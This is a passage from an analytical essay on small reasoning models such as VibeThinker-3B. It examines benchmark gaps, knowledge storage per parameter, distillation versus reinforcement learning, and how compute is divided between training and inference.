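| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 95.8 | 97.9 | 82.5 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 91.7 | 97.5 | 83.1 | 91.9 |

VibeThinker-3B scores slightly higher than Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the AIME, but about 7 points lower on IMO-AnswerBench and nearly 22 points lower on GPQA-Diamond. This is roughly the pattern the hypothesis predicts. However, the two models are less evenly matched in mathematics than their AIME scores suggest. On HMMT 2025, VibeThinker-3B gets about one problem in nine wrong and Gemini 3 Pro about one in forty.

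### Checking claims instead of counting votes

Xu and colleagues also tested a test-time search method they call Claim-Level Reliability Assessment (CLR). The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, then extracts each solution's final answer and five claims that its argument depends on. It then tries to confirm or refute each claim. If a fraction c of a solution's claims survive, the solution gets a reliability of c⁵. CLR adds up the reliabilities of all solutions with the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

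The fifth power penalizes failed claims heavily. A solution with one failed claim has a reliability of 0.8⁵, or 0.33, and one with two failed claims has 0.08. Suppose that 20 of the 32 solutions give the answer 70, each with one failed claim, and the other 12 give 82 with no failed claims. A majority vote returns 70, but CLR returns 82, because 70 scores 20 × 0.33 = 6.6 and 82 scores 12. If every claim passes, CLR is equivalent to a majority vote. Because the model checks its own claims, a wrong answer can still win if the same misconception affects both the solutions and the checks.

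| Benchmark | One attempt | With CLR | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 94.3% | 97.1% | 49% |
| HMMT 2025 | 89.3% | 95.4% | 57% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4% | 80.6% | 18% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 70.2% | 72.9% | 9% |

CLR helped least on GPQA-Diamond, which is expected if many of the errors there come from missing facts. The gain on IMO-AnswerBench was also modest, so some mathematics problems seem to be too hard for the model however many solutions it generates. These gains are measured against a single attempt, so a plain majority vote among the same 32 solutions would probably have produced part of them.

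Search at answer time explains little of how VibeThinker-3B caught up. The model had already tied with DeepSeek V3.2 on the AIME before CLR added 2.8 points. SmolLM3, another model with 3 billion parameters, scores 41.0% on the same problems, also in single attempts. Because the two models are the same size, the 53-point difference must come from their training. For VibeThinker-1.5B, where the base model's score is known, post-training alone added 70 points on AIME 2025.

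In *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, Raschka points out that Xu and colleagues don't disclose the total GPU hours and didn't test the effect of removing each stage of post-training. Nobody outside the group can therefore work out how much of the gain came from the weighting formula, the brevity rewards, the self-distillation or the teachers' solutions. Raschka also repeats the warning that the rival models' scores come from different test set-ups, and would keep the CLR scores separate from ordinary pass@1 scores. The missing GPU hours are the most serious gap for comparing training compute with inference compute, because without them VibeThinker-3B's training compute is unknown.

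### Whether GPQA-Diamond is a test of knowledge

The evidence for the knowledge half of the hypothesis is weaker than the 22-point gap suggests. GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and many of them require several steps of reasoning as well as facts. Parameter count does not seem to explain VibeThinker-3B's low score, because other small models do better. The slightly larger Qwen3.5-4B beats it by 6 points on GPQA-Diamond, despite being 28 points behind on IMO-AnswerBench. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, with 14 billion parameters, practically matches DeepSeek V3.2. VibeThinker-3B may do worse in science partly because its developers concentrated on mathematics and code.

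Post-training also raised VibeThinker-1.5B's GPQA-Diamond score from 16.4% to 46.7% without adding parameters. Part of that gain must come from giving usable answers more often, since guessing among four options would score 25%. VibeThinker-3B scored 23.5 points higher than its predecessor, with twice the parameters, a different base model and a better training recipe.

In their 2025 report, Xu and colleagues gave different explanations for two similar gaps between VibeThinker-1.5B and larger models. They attributed the programming gap to VibeThinker-1.5B's base model, which had seen little code. They seem to have been right. VibeThinker-3B, which started from a base model trained on code, scored 80.2% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 51.1% for the earlier model. They suggested that the gap of 20 to 40 points on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond might instead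 reflect an inherent limit of small models, though elsewhere in the report they wrote that better methods could close it. Given the programming gap, they should have been more cautious about attributing the science gap to size.

Wider comparisons also suggest that GPQA behaves more like a reasoning test. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, collected the published GPQA-Diamond scores of 30 open models and found that, at a fixed size, scores rose about 2 points a month with newer models. Scores on a purely factual test shouldn't rise that fast if facts need parameters. *AI Cartography* (2026) statistically separates each benchmark's specific demands from general capability. Model size strongly affected the part specific to MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, but had almost no effect on the part specific to GPQA.

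### How many facts fit in a parameter

One more direct way to test the hypothesis is to invent facts, train a model on them and measure how many it retains. Researchers generate biographies of fictional people, each with a random birth date, university, employer and so on. Because the details are random, a model cannot deduce them, and researchers can calculate how many bits of information the biographies contain. Using such datasets, *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found a limit of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter.

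At that rate, a model with 3 billion parameters can hold 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and one with 671 billion can hold 1.3 trillion bits. The same work estimates that the 14 billion bits in a 7-billion-parameter model exceed the contents of the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. But a model only gets near the limit if its training repeats each fact many times. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) confirms that capacity grows in proportion to size, and finds that the amount memorized levels off only after about 1,000 passes through the facts. Most obscure facts appear far less often in ordinary training text, so in practice a 3-billion-parameter model will store much less than 6 billion bits of knowledge.

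The storage limit doesn't show that reasoning needs fewer parameters than knowledge. A useful test is to give a model more computation without more parameters, as a looped model does by passing the text through the same layers several times. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) compares such models with ordinary ones of up to 40 million parameters. The models that made four passes stored no more biographical facts than those that made one, and both stored about 2 bits per parameter.

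Looping greatly improved accuracy on nested arithmetic problems, which the models had to answer without writing out steps. On the longest expressions, with up to 24 operations, a two-layer model was right 7.5% of the time after one pass and 78.0% after six. An ordinary model with 12 different layers, which uses as much computation as six passes through the two-layer model, was right 34.8% of the time. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports a similar split in larger looped models trained on ordinary text, which were worse than a billion-parameter model at recalling facts but better at simple reasoning tasks.

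Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, did the reverse and added parameters while holding the computation per token steady, by giving mixture-of-experts models more experts but keeping the number active at once the same. Recall kept improving as experts were added, but reasoning soon levelled off. DeepSeek V3.2 is also a mixture of experts, so if reasoning depends mainly on the parameters active on each token, comparing VibeThinker-3B with DeepSeek's full 671 billion parameters exaggerates the small model's handicap in mathematics, though not in knowledge.

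Jelassi and colleagues also proved a limit on how far reasoning can be compressed. A one-layer mixture of experts below a certain width can't solve some problems about paths in a graph, however many experts it has, while a slightly wider dense model can. The proof doesn't establish how small a deep model can be and still solve olympiad problems, especially one that writes out its reasoning.

At a larger scale, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, asked how to divide a fixed pretraining budget between parameters and data. They trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters and tested them on factual questions and, as a stand-in for reasoning, on code. Factual questions favored a larger model trained on less data, while code favored a smaller model trained on more. The difference persisted when the training text contained equal shares of material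 relevant to each task, although they checked this only at their smallest budget.

All of these experiments use models trained for the purpose, some of them tiny. For released models, the best evidence is Li's own test of about 1,300 obscure facts, such as the year a particular bridge opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 points to the score. At that rate, a 671-billion-parameter model should score 37 points higher than a 3-billion-parameter one, three times the gap between DeepSeek V3.2 and VibeThinker-3B on GPQA-Diamond. For mixtures of experts, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters did, which fits Jelassi and colleagues' result.

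Li also found that factual recall at a fixed model size had barely improved over time. Scores rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They would have risen by 1.3 points a month if factual recall had followed the trend that others have reported for general capability per parameter, which doubles every three and a half months.

Li sorted the test questions by running six models of increasing size, and discarded about 15% because a smaller model had got them right and a larger one wrong. This filtering must strengthen the link between size and score. But the link doesn't depend on it entirely, since the ten models with published scores on SimpleQA, a factual benchmark made by others, showed much the same pattern. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) likewise reports that larger open models answer more factual questions correctly, though they are not consistently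 less prone to making up answers.

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the knowledge and reasoning of 16 models on 24 benchmarks. Within a model family, knowledge scores rose fairly steadily with size, while reasoning scores rose less regularly and often flattened out among the largest models. Wang and colleagues don't claim that size caused the pattern, because larger models also differ from smaller ones in their data and training.

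This evidence strongly supports the claim that storing facts takes many parameters. The evidence that reasoning takes few is more varied and indirect. The obvious experiment would be to train models of several sizes with the VibeThinker recipe and compare their scores on mathematics and on obscure facts, but nobody has run it.

### Stored facts and retrieved facts

Reasoning and knowledge are also less separate than the hypothesis suggests. According to *Thinking to Recall* (2026), models that fail to produce a fact when they answer immediately can often retrieve it after reasoning, and weaker models benefit more. Training a small model to reason can therefore raise its score on a knowledge test without adding to its stored knowledge. In 30 pairs of models that Li tested with and without extended reasoning, however, the reasoning versions scored only 2.3 points higher on average, and the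 advantage vanished on the most obscure questions.

A developer might get around the storage limit by letting a small model look facts up, which would leave only the reasoning core to train. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested this with models of 360 million to 8 billion parameters. Even when given passages certain to contain the answer, models below 7 billion parameters failed on 85% to 100% of the questions they couldn't answer alone. The added text also caused the models to lose at least 42% of the answers they had previously got right.

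Pandey used general-purpose models from the SmolLM2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which had not received the kind of reasoning training that VibeThinker-3B did. That training might make a small model better at reading, but VibeThinker-3B isn't yet suited to looking things up because, according to its model card, as Raschka notes, its developers did not train it to call tools.

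## The view that small models draw on the training compute of large ones

VibeThinker-3B learned from solutions that stronger models wrote, and rStar-Math's first training data came from a model with 236 billion parameters. On this view, these are the most important facts about both systems. The developer of a small model reports a training run that used little compute, but that run works only because someone has already used far more compute to train a large model. If this is right, self-generated data depends on large training runs and doesn't replace them.

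### Four costs behind one small model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The total compute behind a distilled model includes pretraining the student's base model, training the teacher, generating the data, and post-training the student. Xu and colleagues don't name VibeThinker-3B's teachers, so nobody can calculate this total for it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports most of the figures for a larger student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on 800,000 examples from R1.

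| Cost | What it covers | Operations (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen2.5-32B, 18 trillion tokens | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Teacher: pretraining | DeepSeek-V3-Base, 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Teacher: post-training | R1 and its forerunner R1-Zero, 142,000 GPU hours | 2 × 10²³ |
| Data generation | 5,000 GPU hours | 7 × 10²¹ |
| Student's post-training | Three passes through 800,000 examples | 2 × 10²¹ |

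The pretraining rows use the 6ND formula. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives Qwen3's pretraining text as 36 trillion tokens, twice as much as Qwen2.5's, so I used 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. To convert GPU hours, I assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each H800 chip, about 40% of its maximum. That rate is probably too high for reinforcement learning and for generating data. The last row assumes 5,000 tokens per example.

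The teacher accounts for half of the total compute, while generating the data and training the student on it account for about 0.1%. The teacher's share is larger for smaller students. Training a 3-billion-parameter base model on 18 trillion tokens takes 3.2 × 10²³ operations, and training a teacher like R1 takes about eleven times as many.

Larger models may also have written part of the base model's pretraining text. For Qwen3, Alibaba had several Qwen2.5 models write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions with answers, and code. If a 72-billion-parameter model wrote one trillion of those tokens, writing them took 1.4 × 10²³ operations, about a twelfth of the compute used to pretrain Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on web pages and e-books, but found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

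### When to charge the student for its teacher

A company that wants one more small model can download both the base model and the teacher, so it pays only for the items in the last two rows of the table. The teacher's training is a sunk cost, because that money has already been spent whether or not the company goes ahead.

A laboratory that plans a whole family of models has to count the teacher's training compute, but can divide it among the students. DeepSeek trained six students on the same 800,000 examples. Dividing the compute equally gives each student about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, or less if part of the total is assigned to direct use of R1.

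Neither method shows whether developers could do without large training runs. Someone has to train the teacher once, however many students share it, so all of its training compute counts for this question, but only if the students needed the teacher. If a small model could have reached the same score by reinforcement learning alone, the teacher saved at most the compute that reinforcement learning would have used, and attributing more than that to the student would be wrong.

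### Distillation and reinforcement learning on the same base

DeepSeek tested this with two copies of Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps with 512 attempts per step, so that copy learned from more than five million of its own attempts. It trained the other on R1's 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
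|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, vote among 64 attempts | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model did better on the AIME with one attempt than the model trained with reinforcement learning did with a vote over 64 attempts. However, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning wasn't the best possible. *DAPO* (2025) reached 50% from the same base model in half as many steps, while plain GRPO reached only 30%. If the choice of method can make a difference of 20 points, DeepSeek's 47% is not the limit of what reinforcement learning can achieve from this base. But DAPO still scored 23 points below the distilled model.

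Alibaba made a similar comparison with Qwen3-8B, starting both runs from a checkpoint that had already learned from larger models' solutions. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours and reached 67.6% on AIME 2024 and 55.5% on AIME 2025. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solutions and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives each token, took 1,800 GPU hours and reached 74.4% and 65.5%. It also raised the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning left that share unchanged.

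These GPU hours leave out the teacher's training. Pretraining Alibaba's flagship, which has 22 billion active parameters, took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3.3 million GPU hours at the rate I assumed above. Distillation saved about 16,000 hours on the 8-billion-parameter model, so it would take about 200 such students for the savings to equal the flagship's pretraining. A laboratory that had no teacher and wanted only one small model would have used far less compute with reinforcement learning, though the model would have scored lower.

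*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, found that the DAPO model outscored DeepSeek's distilled model, averaging 93.6% to 91.4% across GSM8K, Minerva and MATH-500. These problems are much easier than the AIME's, and both models get nearly all of them right, so a two-point lead is weak evidence about hard problems. Another model trained by reinforcement learning from the same base averaged only 85.1%, which again suggests that the details of the training matter a great deal.

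### What a base model can do in hundreds of attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. That would explain why a model can learn less from five million attempts of its own than from 800,000 examples by a teacher.

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions, giving both up to 1,024 attempts per problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. With one attempt, the trained versions were well ahead. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On the Minerva problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led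 its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved with one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

A calculation shows how both can happen. If a base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Training that raises the 1% to 80% makes the model much more useful but adds only 8 points to pass@256. If the same training makes the model stop trying an unusual approach that another problem needs, pass@256 on that problem can drop from 92% to nearly zero.

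With so many attempts, a base model could get the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model gave at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and for five of six on AIME 2024. Lucky guesses are even less likely in programming, where a solution has to pass every test.

Distillation, by contrast, let DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solve clearly more problems than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however many attempts each had. If Yue and colleagues are right, a small model's base model and teacher determine the range of problems it can solve, and reinforcement learning then makes it more reliable within that range. The base model and teacher are also the two largest entries in the table.

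That is still very useful to a user who has no answer key for picking the right solution out of 256. The finding also partly supports the first view. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) describes an experiment in which Karan and Du matched the performance of reinforcement learning without further training. They resampled a base model's solutions, favoring those to which the model assigned high probability. In that experiment, extra inference compute replaced post-training, though not pretraining.

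### Replies from longer and different training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer reinforcement learning would change the result. The ProRL project trained for longer by penalizing the model for drifting too far from a reference copy and periodically replacing that copy with a newer one. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) says that ProRL's developers reported solutions that sampling from the base model could not reach, with the largest gains where the base model had been weak. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), describes gains on some difficult programming problems and unfamiliar tasks, but says performance on other tasks levelled off.

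*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fall in pass@256 doesn't prove a model has learned nothing new. Reinforcement learning typically makes eight attempts at each training problem. If one succeeds, the model's success rate on that problem is probably around one in eight, and its pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. More training on the problem can't raise pass@256, but it can still make the model's solutions less varied. In the paper's training run, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

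They also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. When they concentrated training on problems that the model rarely or never solved, pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from the base model's 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On three other benchmarks, pass@256 stayed within half a percentage point of the base model's.

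*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports three newly solved AIME 2025 problems, after training Qwen3-4B-Base with a different objective. This is better evidence because both models had 4,096 attempts at each problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, but only a 2% chance of failing 4,096 times. The result in *PRISM* (2026) is weak because an 8-billion-parameter model learned to solve programming problems that it had failed in only 16 attempts. A model that already solved such problems 5% of the time would often fail 16 times in a row.

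The clearest example of a new ability comes from an artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a model had to solve grammar problems within 256 tokens, and the ordinary solutions to the hardest problems were too long to fit. The pretrained model almost never solved these problems, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved them reliably within 16 attempts.

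The most thorough study of released models, *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), compared 20 reinforcement-trained models with the models they started from. Yang divided each gain into three parts: finishing more solutions within the token limit, getting more of the finished solutions right, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The last part, minus the problems that only the starting model solved, added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of mathematics and physics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and just 3.5% of these cases held up after more attempts or a closer reading.

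One of the 20 was a later version of ProRL, and its entire gain in physics came from finishing more solutions within its limit. All 20 started from models that already wrote long chains of reasoning and that distillation had already improved, so any gain from ProRL came on top of distillation.

Results from smaller experiments mostly match Yang's. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after training, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a team that gave the base and trained versions of its model 64 attempts at 30 problems. The base model solved 20 and the trained one 19, and the team cancelled a planned longer run. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) did raise pass@256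 above the base model's, but it used a teacher to guide the model through problems at or beyond the edge of its ability.

So reinforcement learning sometimes adds something new, but in competition mathematics the additions amount to about three AIME problems and show up only over hundreds or thousands of attempts. Most of the ability of the small models released so far probably came from the training compute of large ones, as the third view holds.

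### A small model without a teacher

A decisive test of whether small models have to get their ability from larger ones would be to train a small model with no larger model's output in any of its training data, including the pretraining text. If self-generated data can replace model size, enough reinforcement learning should bring this model close to distilled models of the same size. If small models need larger models' output, its performance should level off well below theirs.

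The nearest case in *DeepSeek-R1* is Qwen2-Math-7B. DeepSeek chose it because Alibaba had released it in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1, so its training data could not have included the long solutions that reasoning models write. After about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The model improved a great deal without a reasoning teacher, although its pretraining text may still have included ordinary writing by larger models.

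DeepSeek used reinforcement learning in much the same way on models of three sizes. These are their scores on AIME 2024, next to those of students that learned from R1:

| Parameters | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 22.3% | 55.5% |
| 32 billion | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| 671 billion | 77.9% | |

Among the models trained with reinforcement learning alone, the larger ones did much better. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with a teacher beat the 32-billion-parameter model trained without one. The third view predicts this pattern, but the models differed in more than size. The three base models in the middle column had different training data, and the distilled 7-billion-parameter model started from a newer base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. DeepSeek also reports that its earliest attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model brought no meaningful gain on the AIME,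 because the model began to repeat itself as its solutions got longer. Since the later attempt succeeded, and DAPO then improved on DeepSeek's method, 22.3% is unlikely to be the limit for a model of this size.

There is also some evidence that models discover less through reinforcement learning if they have already learned from worked solutions. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints from pretraining, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When the model first learned from correct solutions to the same problems, reinforcement learning only made it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Yang's 20 models had all been through distillation. They may have learned to solve so few new problems because distillation had already taught them what they would otherwise have discovered through reinforcement learning.

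A cleaner experiment, and a feasible one, would be to pretrain a small model on text from before language models wrote much of the web. There is enough such text, since Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Pretraining a 3-billion-parameter model on that much text takes about 2.5 × 10²² operations, or 17,500 GPU hours at the rate I assumed above, which is about what Alibaba used for reinforcement learning on its 8-billion-parameter model. Because Qwen2.5 was trained on far more text, 18 trillion tokens, the fair comparison would be with a second model trained on the same amount of text as the first, part of it written by larger models.

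## The view that training and inference compute are complements

Training compute and inference compute are called complements because a small model can make up for less training with more computation at answer time, but only up to a point. After that, another thousand attempts hardly help, and the developer needs a better-trained model.

### How far one kind of compute can replace the other

*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), written for Epoch AI, covers five techniques. Overtraining and pruning reduce the compute needed to run a model. Pruning does this by removing the least important parameters from a trained model. Tree search, repeated sampling and chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, use more inference compute to get better answers from the same model.

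For most of these techniques, they drew a curve through the combinations of training and inference compute that give equal performance. The curve slopes in the middle, where a developer can use less of one kind of compute by using more of the other. Toward the ends it runs almost parallel to the axes, so the whole curve looks like a letter L.

The Chinchilla law produces such a curve for overtraining. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, these four models would all have the same loss as Chinchilla:

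| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Compute per generated token (Chinchilla = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 17.5 billion | about 30 trillion | 5 | 0.25 |
| 14 billion | about 140 trillion | 20 | 0.2 |

Halving Chinchilla's size while keeping the same loss takes only 30% more training compute. Going from a quarter of its size to a fifth nearly quadruples the training compute, and below about 11 billion parameters no amount of training text is enough to reach that loss. A model larger than Chinchilla with the same loss would take more compute both to train and to run.

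Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists the widest range that Villalobos and Atkinson found for each technique. Converted from orders of magnitude, the ranges are:

| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 16-fold | 5-fold |
| Pruning | about 10-fold | about 10-fold |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Repeated sampling, answers expensive to check | 10-fold | 28-fold |
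| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

Their rule of thumb is that each technique cuts one kind of compute by about a factor of ten and increases the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Combining two techniques that work in different ways can save a factor of 100 to 1,000. Overtraining combines well with tree search but not with pruning, because overtraining and pruning both shrink the model.

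The ranges also change as models improve. For tree search, the range suddenly shrinks to almost nothing as a model approaches perfect performance, but it widens for repeated sampling with checking that takes little compute.

Repeated sampling in competition mathematics can happen with or without an answer key. Someone who asks a model a new AIME question has no key, so picking the right answer from many attempts is hard. A laboratory that generates solutions for training has the key and can discard wrong answers with very little computation. This may be why self-generated data has improved small models more than search at answer time has.

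Villalobos and Atkinson gave no range for chain of thought because, in 2023, a model usually either used it or didn't. Reasoning models have since made longer chains one of the main ways to spend inference compute, so the survey has a large gap. Its rule still roughly fits later models. In MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match a GPQA-Diamond score that others reached with 111,300. (The article calls this 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts work out at 1.2.)

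### Why a laboratory should spend similar amounts on both

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once said that the company's models generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Language models at that time trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and a training token takes three times as much compute as a generated one. A year of inference therefore used about as much compute as one large training run, and Epoch AI argues that this was not a coincidence.

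Suppose a laboratory spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If ten times as much training lets it cut inference tenfold at the same performance, its total compute falls from 101 units to 20.

The same reasoning works for small changes. Call training compute T and inference compute I. If 1% more training saves 1% of inference, the change costs 0.01T and saves 0.01I, so it pays as long as I is larger than T. The total is lowest when the two are equal. If 1% more training saves 2% of inference, the laboratory should keep shifting compute to training until T is twice I. In general, if β orders of magnitude of training compute can replace α orders of magnitude of inference compute, the cheapest split is

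$$\frac{T}{T+I}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},\qquad \frac{I}{T+I}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The result doesn't depend much on the exact rate. One kind of compute should be ten times the other only if α is ten times β or a tenth of it. In the table of techniques, the ratio of α to β stays between about 0.6 and 2.

Epoch AI assumes that a laboratory can move compute freely between training and inference and knows in advance how much its customers will use the model. Its calculation also leaves out memory limits and the usually lower price of compute bought later. The trade-off only has to hold near the laboratory's actual position on the curve, and Epoch AI says the argument is most likely to fail if the known techniques run out.

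The Chinchilla figures show both outcomes. If customers need 10 trillion tokens, the 35-billion-parameter model has the lowest total compute of the four, with 52% going to training. If they need 1,000 trillion, the best size is about 15 or 16 billion parameters, and inference takes more than five times as much compute as training. A smaller model would use less compute per token at inference, but the compute needed to train it would rise steeply.

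In a later article, Epoch AI extended the argument from one model's costs to the amount of work that a whole stock of chips can do. Running twice as many copies of a model produces twice the output, so output must equal I multiplied by something that depends only on T. If dividing T by some number x and multiplying I by x to the power c leaves output unchanged, then

$$\text{output}\propto I\cdot T^{c}$$

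The earlier estimates of c are around 1. If c is 1, doubling either kind of compute doubles output, and doubling both quadruples it. A laboratory that put 90% of a fixed budget into either one would get 36% of the output of an equal split. Epoch AI adds that the relationship holds only over a few orders of magnitude, and that beyond some level more training would not further improve performance on a given task.

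However, this formula is a poor guide to competition mathematics because it measures the quantity of work, not the difficulty of the hardest problem a model can solve. Twice as many copies of a model can write twice as much code of a given quality, but they don't solve twice as many olympiad problems. For example, rStar-Math solved only one more AIME problem when it made four times as many attempts.

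Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a better reason to expect that hard problems require both training and inference compute. Reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that they previously could not do with any amount of test-time compute, largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. A developer therefore needs compute for the training and then for the longer answers. The article's examples are the long tasks that the evaluation group METR uses to test AI agents, many of which need more steps than a short answer allows. The argument is weaker in competition mathematics, where Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable.

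More training can also reduce the inference needed for a fixed level of performance. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini generated about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million tokens for the same score. Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell only about threefold, because each GPT-5.2 token is more expensive.

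### What happens when the number of attempts enters the scaling law

None of this tells a developer how large a model to build when it plans to make many attempts at each problem. Roberts and colleagues address that question with the Train-to-Test law, which adds the number of attempts, k, to the Chinchilla formula:

$$L(N,D,k)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+\frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

L is now the average negative logarithm of pass@k on a set of test problems, so a lower L means a better chance that at least one attempt is right. The constants are fitted to these problems and differ from the ones for general text. A developer chooses N, D and k to make L as small as possible within two budgets:

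$$6ND\le C_{\text{train}},\qquad 2Nk\le C_{\text{inf}}$$

The training budget covers the whole training run. The inference budget covers the k attempts and is measured in operations per generated token, assuming that solutions are equally long.

Under the Chinchilla law, size has no cost at answer time. Here a model with N parameters can make at most C_inf/2N attempts, which turns the last term into

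$$G\left(\frac{2N}{C_{\text{inf}}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

This term grows with N. A larger model makes better attempts but fewer of them, so the best size is smaller than Chinchilla's, and the saved training compute is used to train on more text.

Roberts and colleagues fitted the law to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They also trained heavily overtrained models and compared them with conventional ones on the same two budgets, 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations for training and 2 × 10⁹ per token for answering. Here are the best models on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word:

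| | Overtrained model | Chinchilla-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 37 million | 455 million |
| Training tokens | 115 billion | 9.4 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 3,100 | 21 |
| Attempts per problem | 27 | 2 |
| At least one attempt right | 49.9% | 27.3% |

Overtrained models outperformed conventional ones on all eight tasks. The largest gap was on simple arithmetic reasoning, where they scored 57.9% against 18.4%. In that comparison and four others, the conventional model had 901 million parameters, so it could make only one attempt. Its training budget also allowed only five tokens per parameter, which makes it a rather weak baseline.

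The law also predicted the new overtrained models' results fairly well, with an average relative error of 2.8% when fitted only to the 85 conventional models. A second version, which predicts accuracy directly and allows some problems to be harder than others, had an error of 8.4%, and its optimal models were even smaller. Overtrained models also stayed ahead after fine-tuning on three of the tasks, though the law's optimum then shifted toward somewhat less overtraining. This shift fits earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

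These experiments were very different from the case of VibeThinker-3B. All the models had under a billion parameters, so the tasks had to be simple. Some scores were still tiny. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the overtrained model won by 0.14% to 0.07% before fine-tuning. Roberts and colleagues extend their forecasts to training runs of 10²⁵ operations, about 400,000 times the largest they tested.

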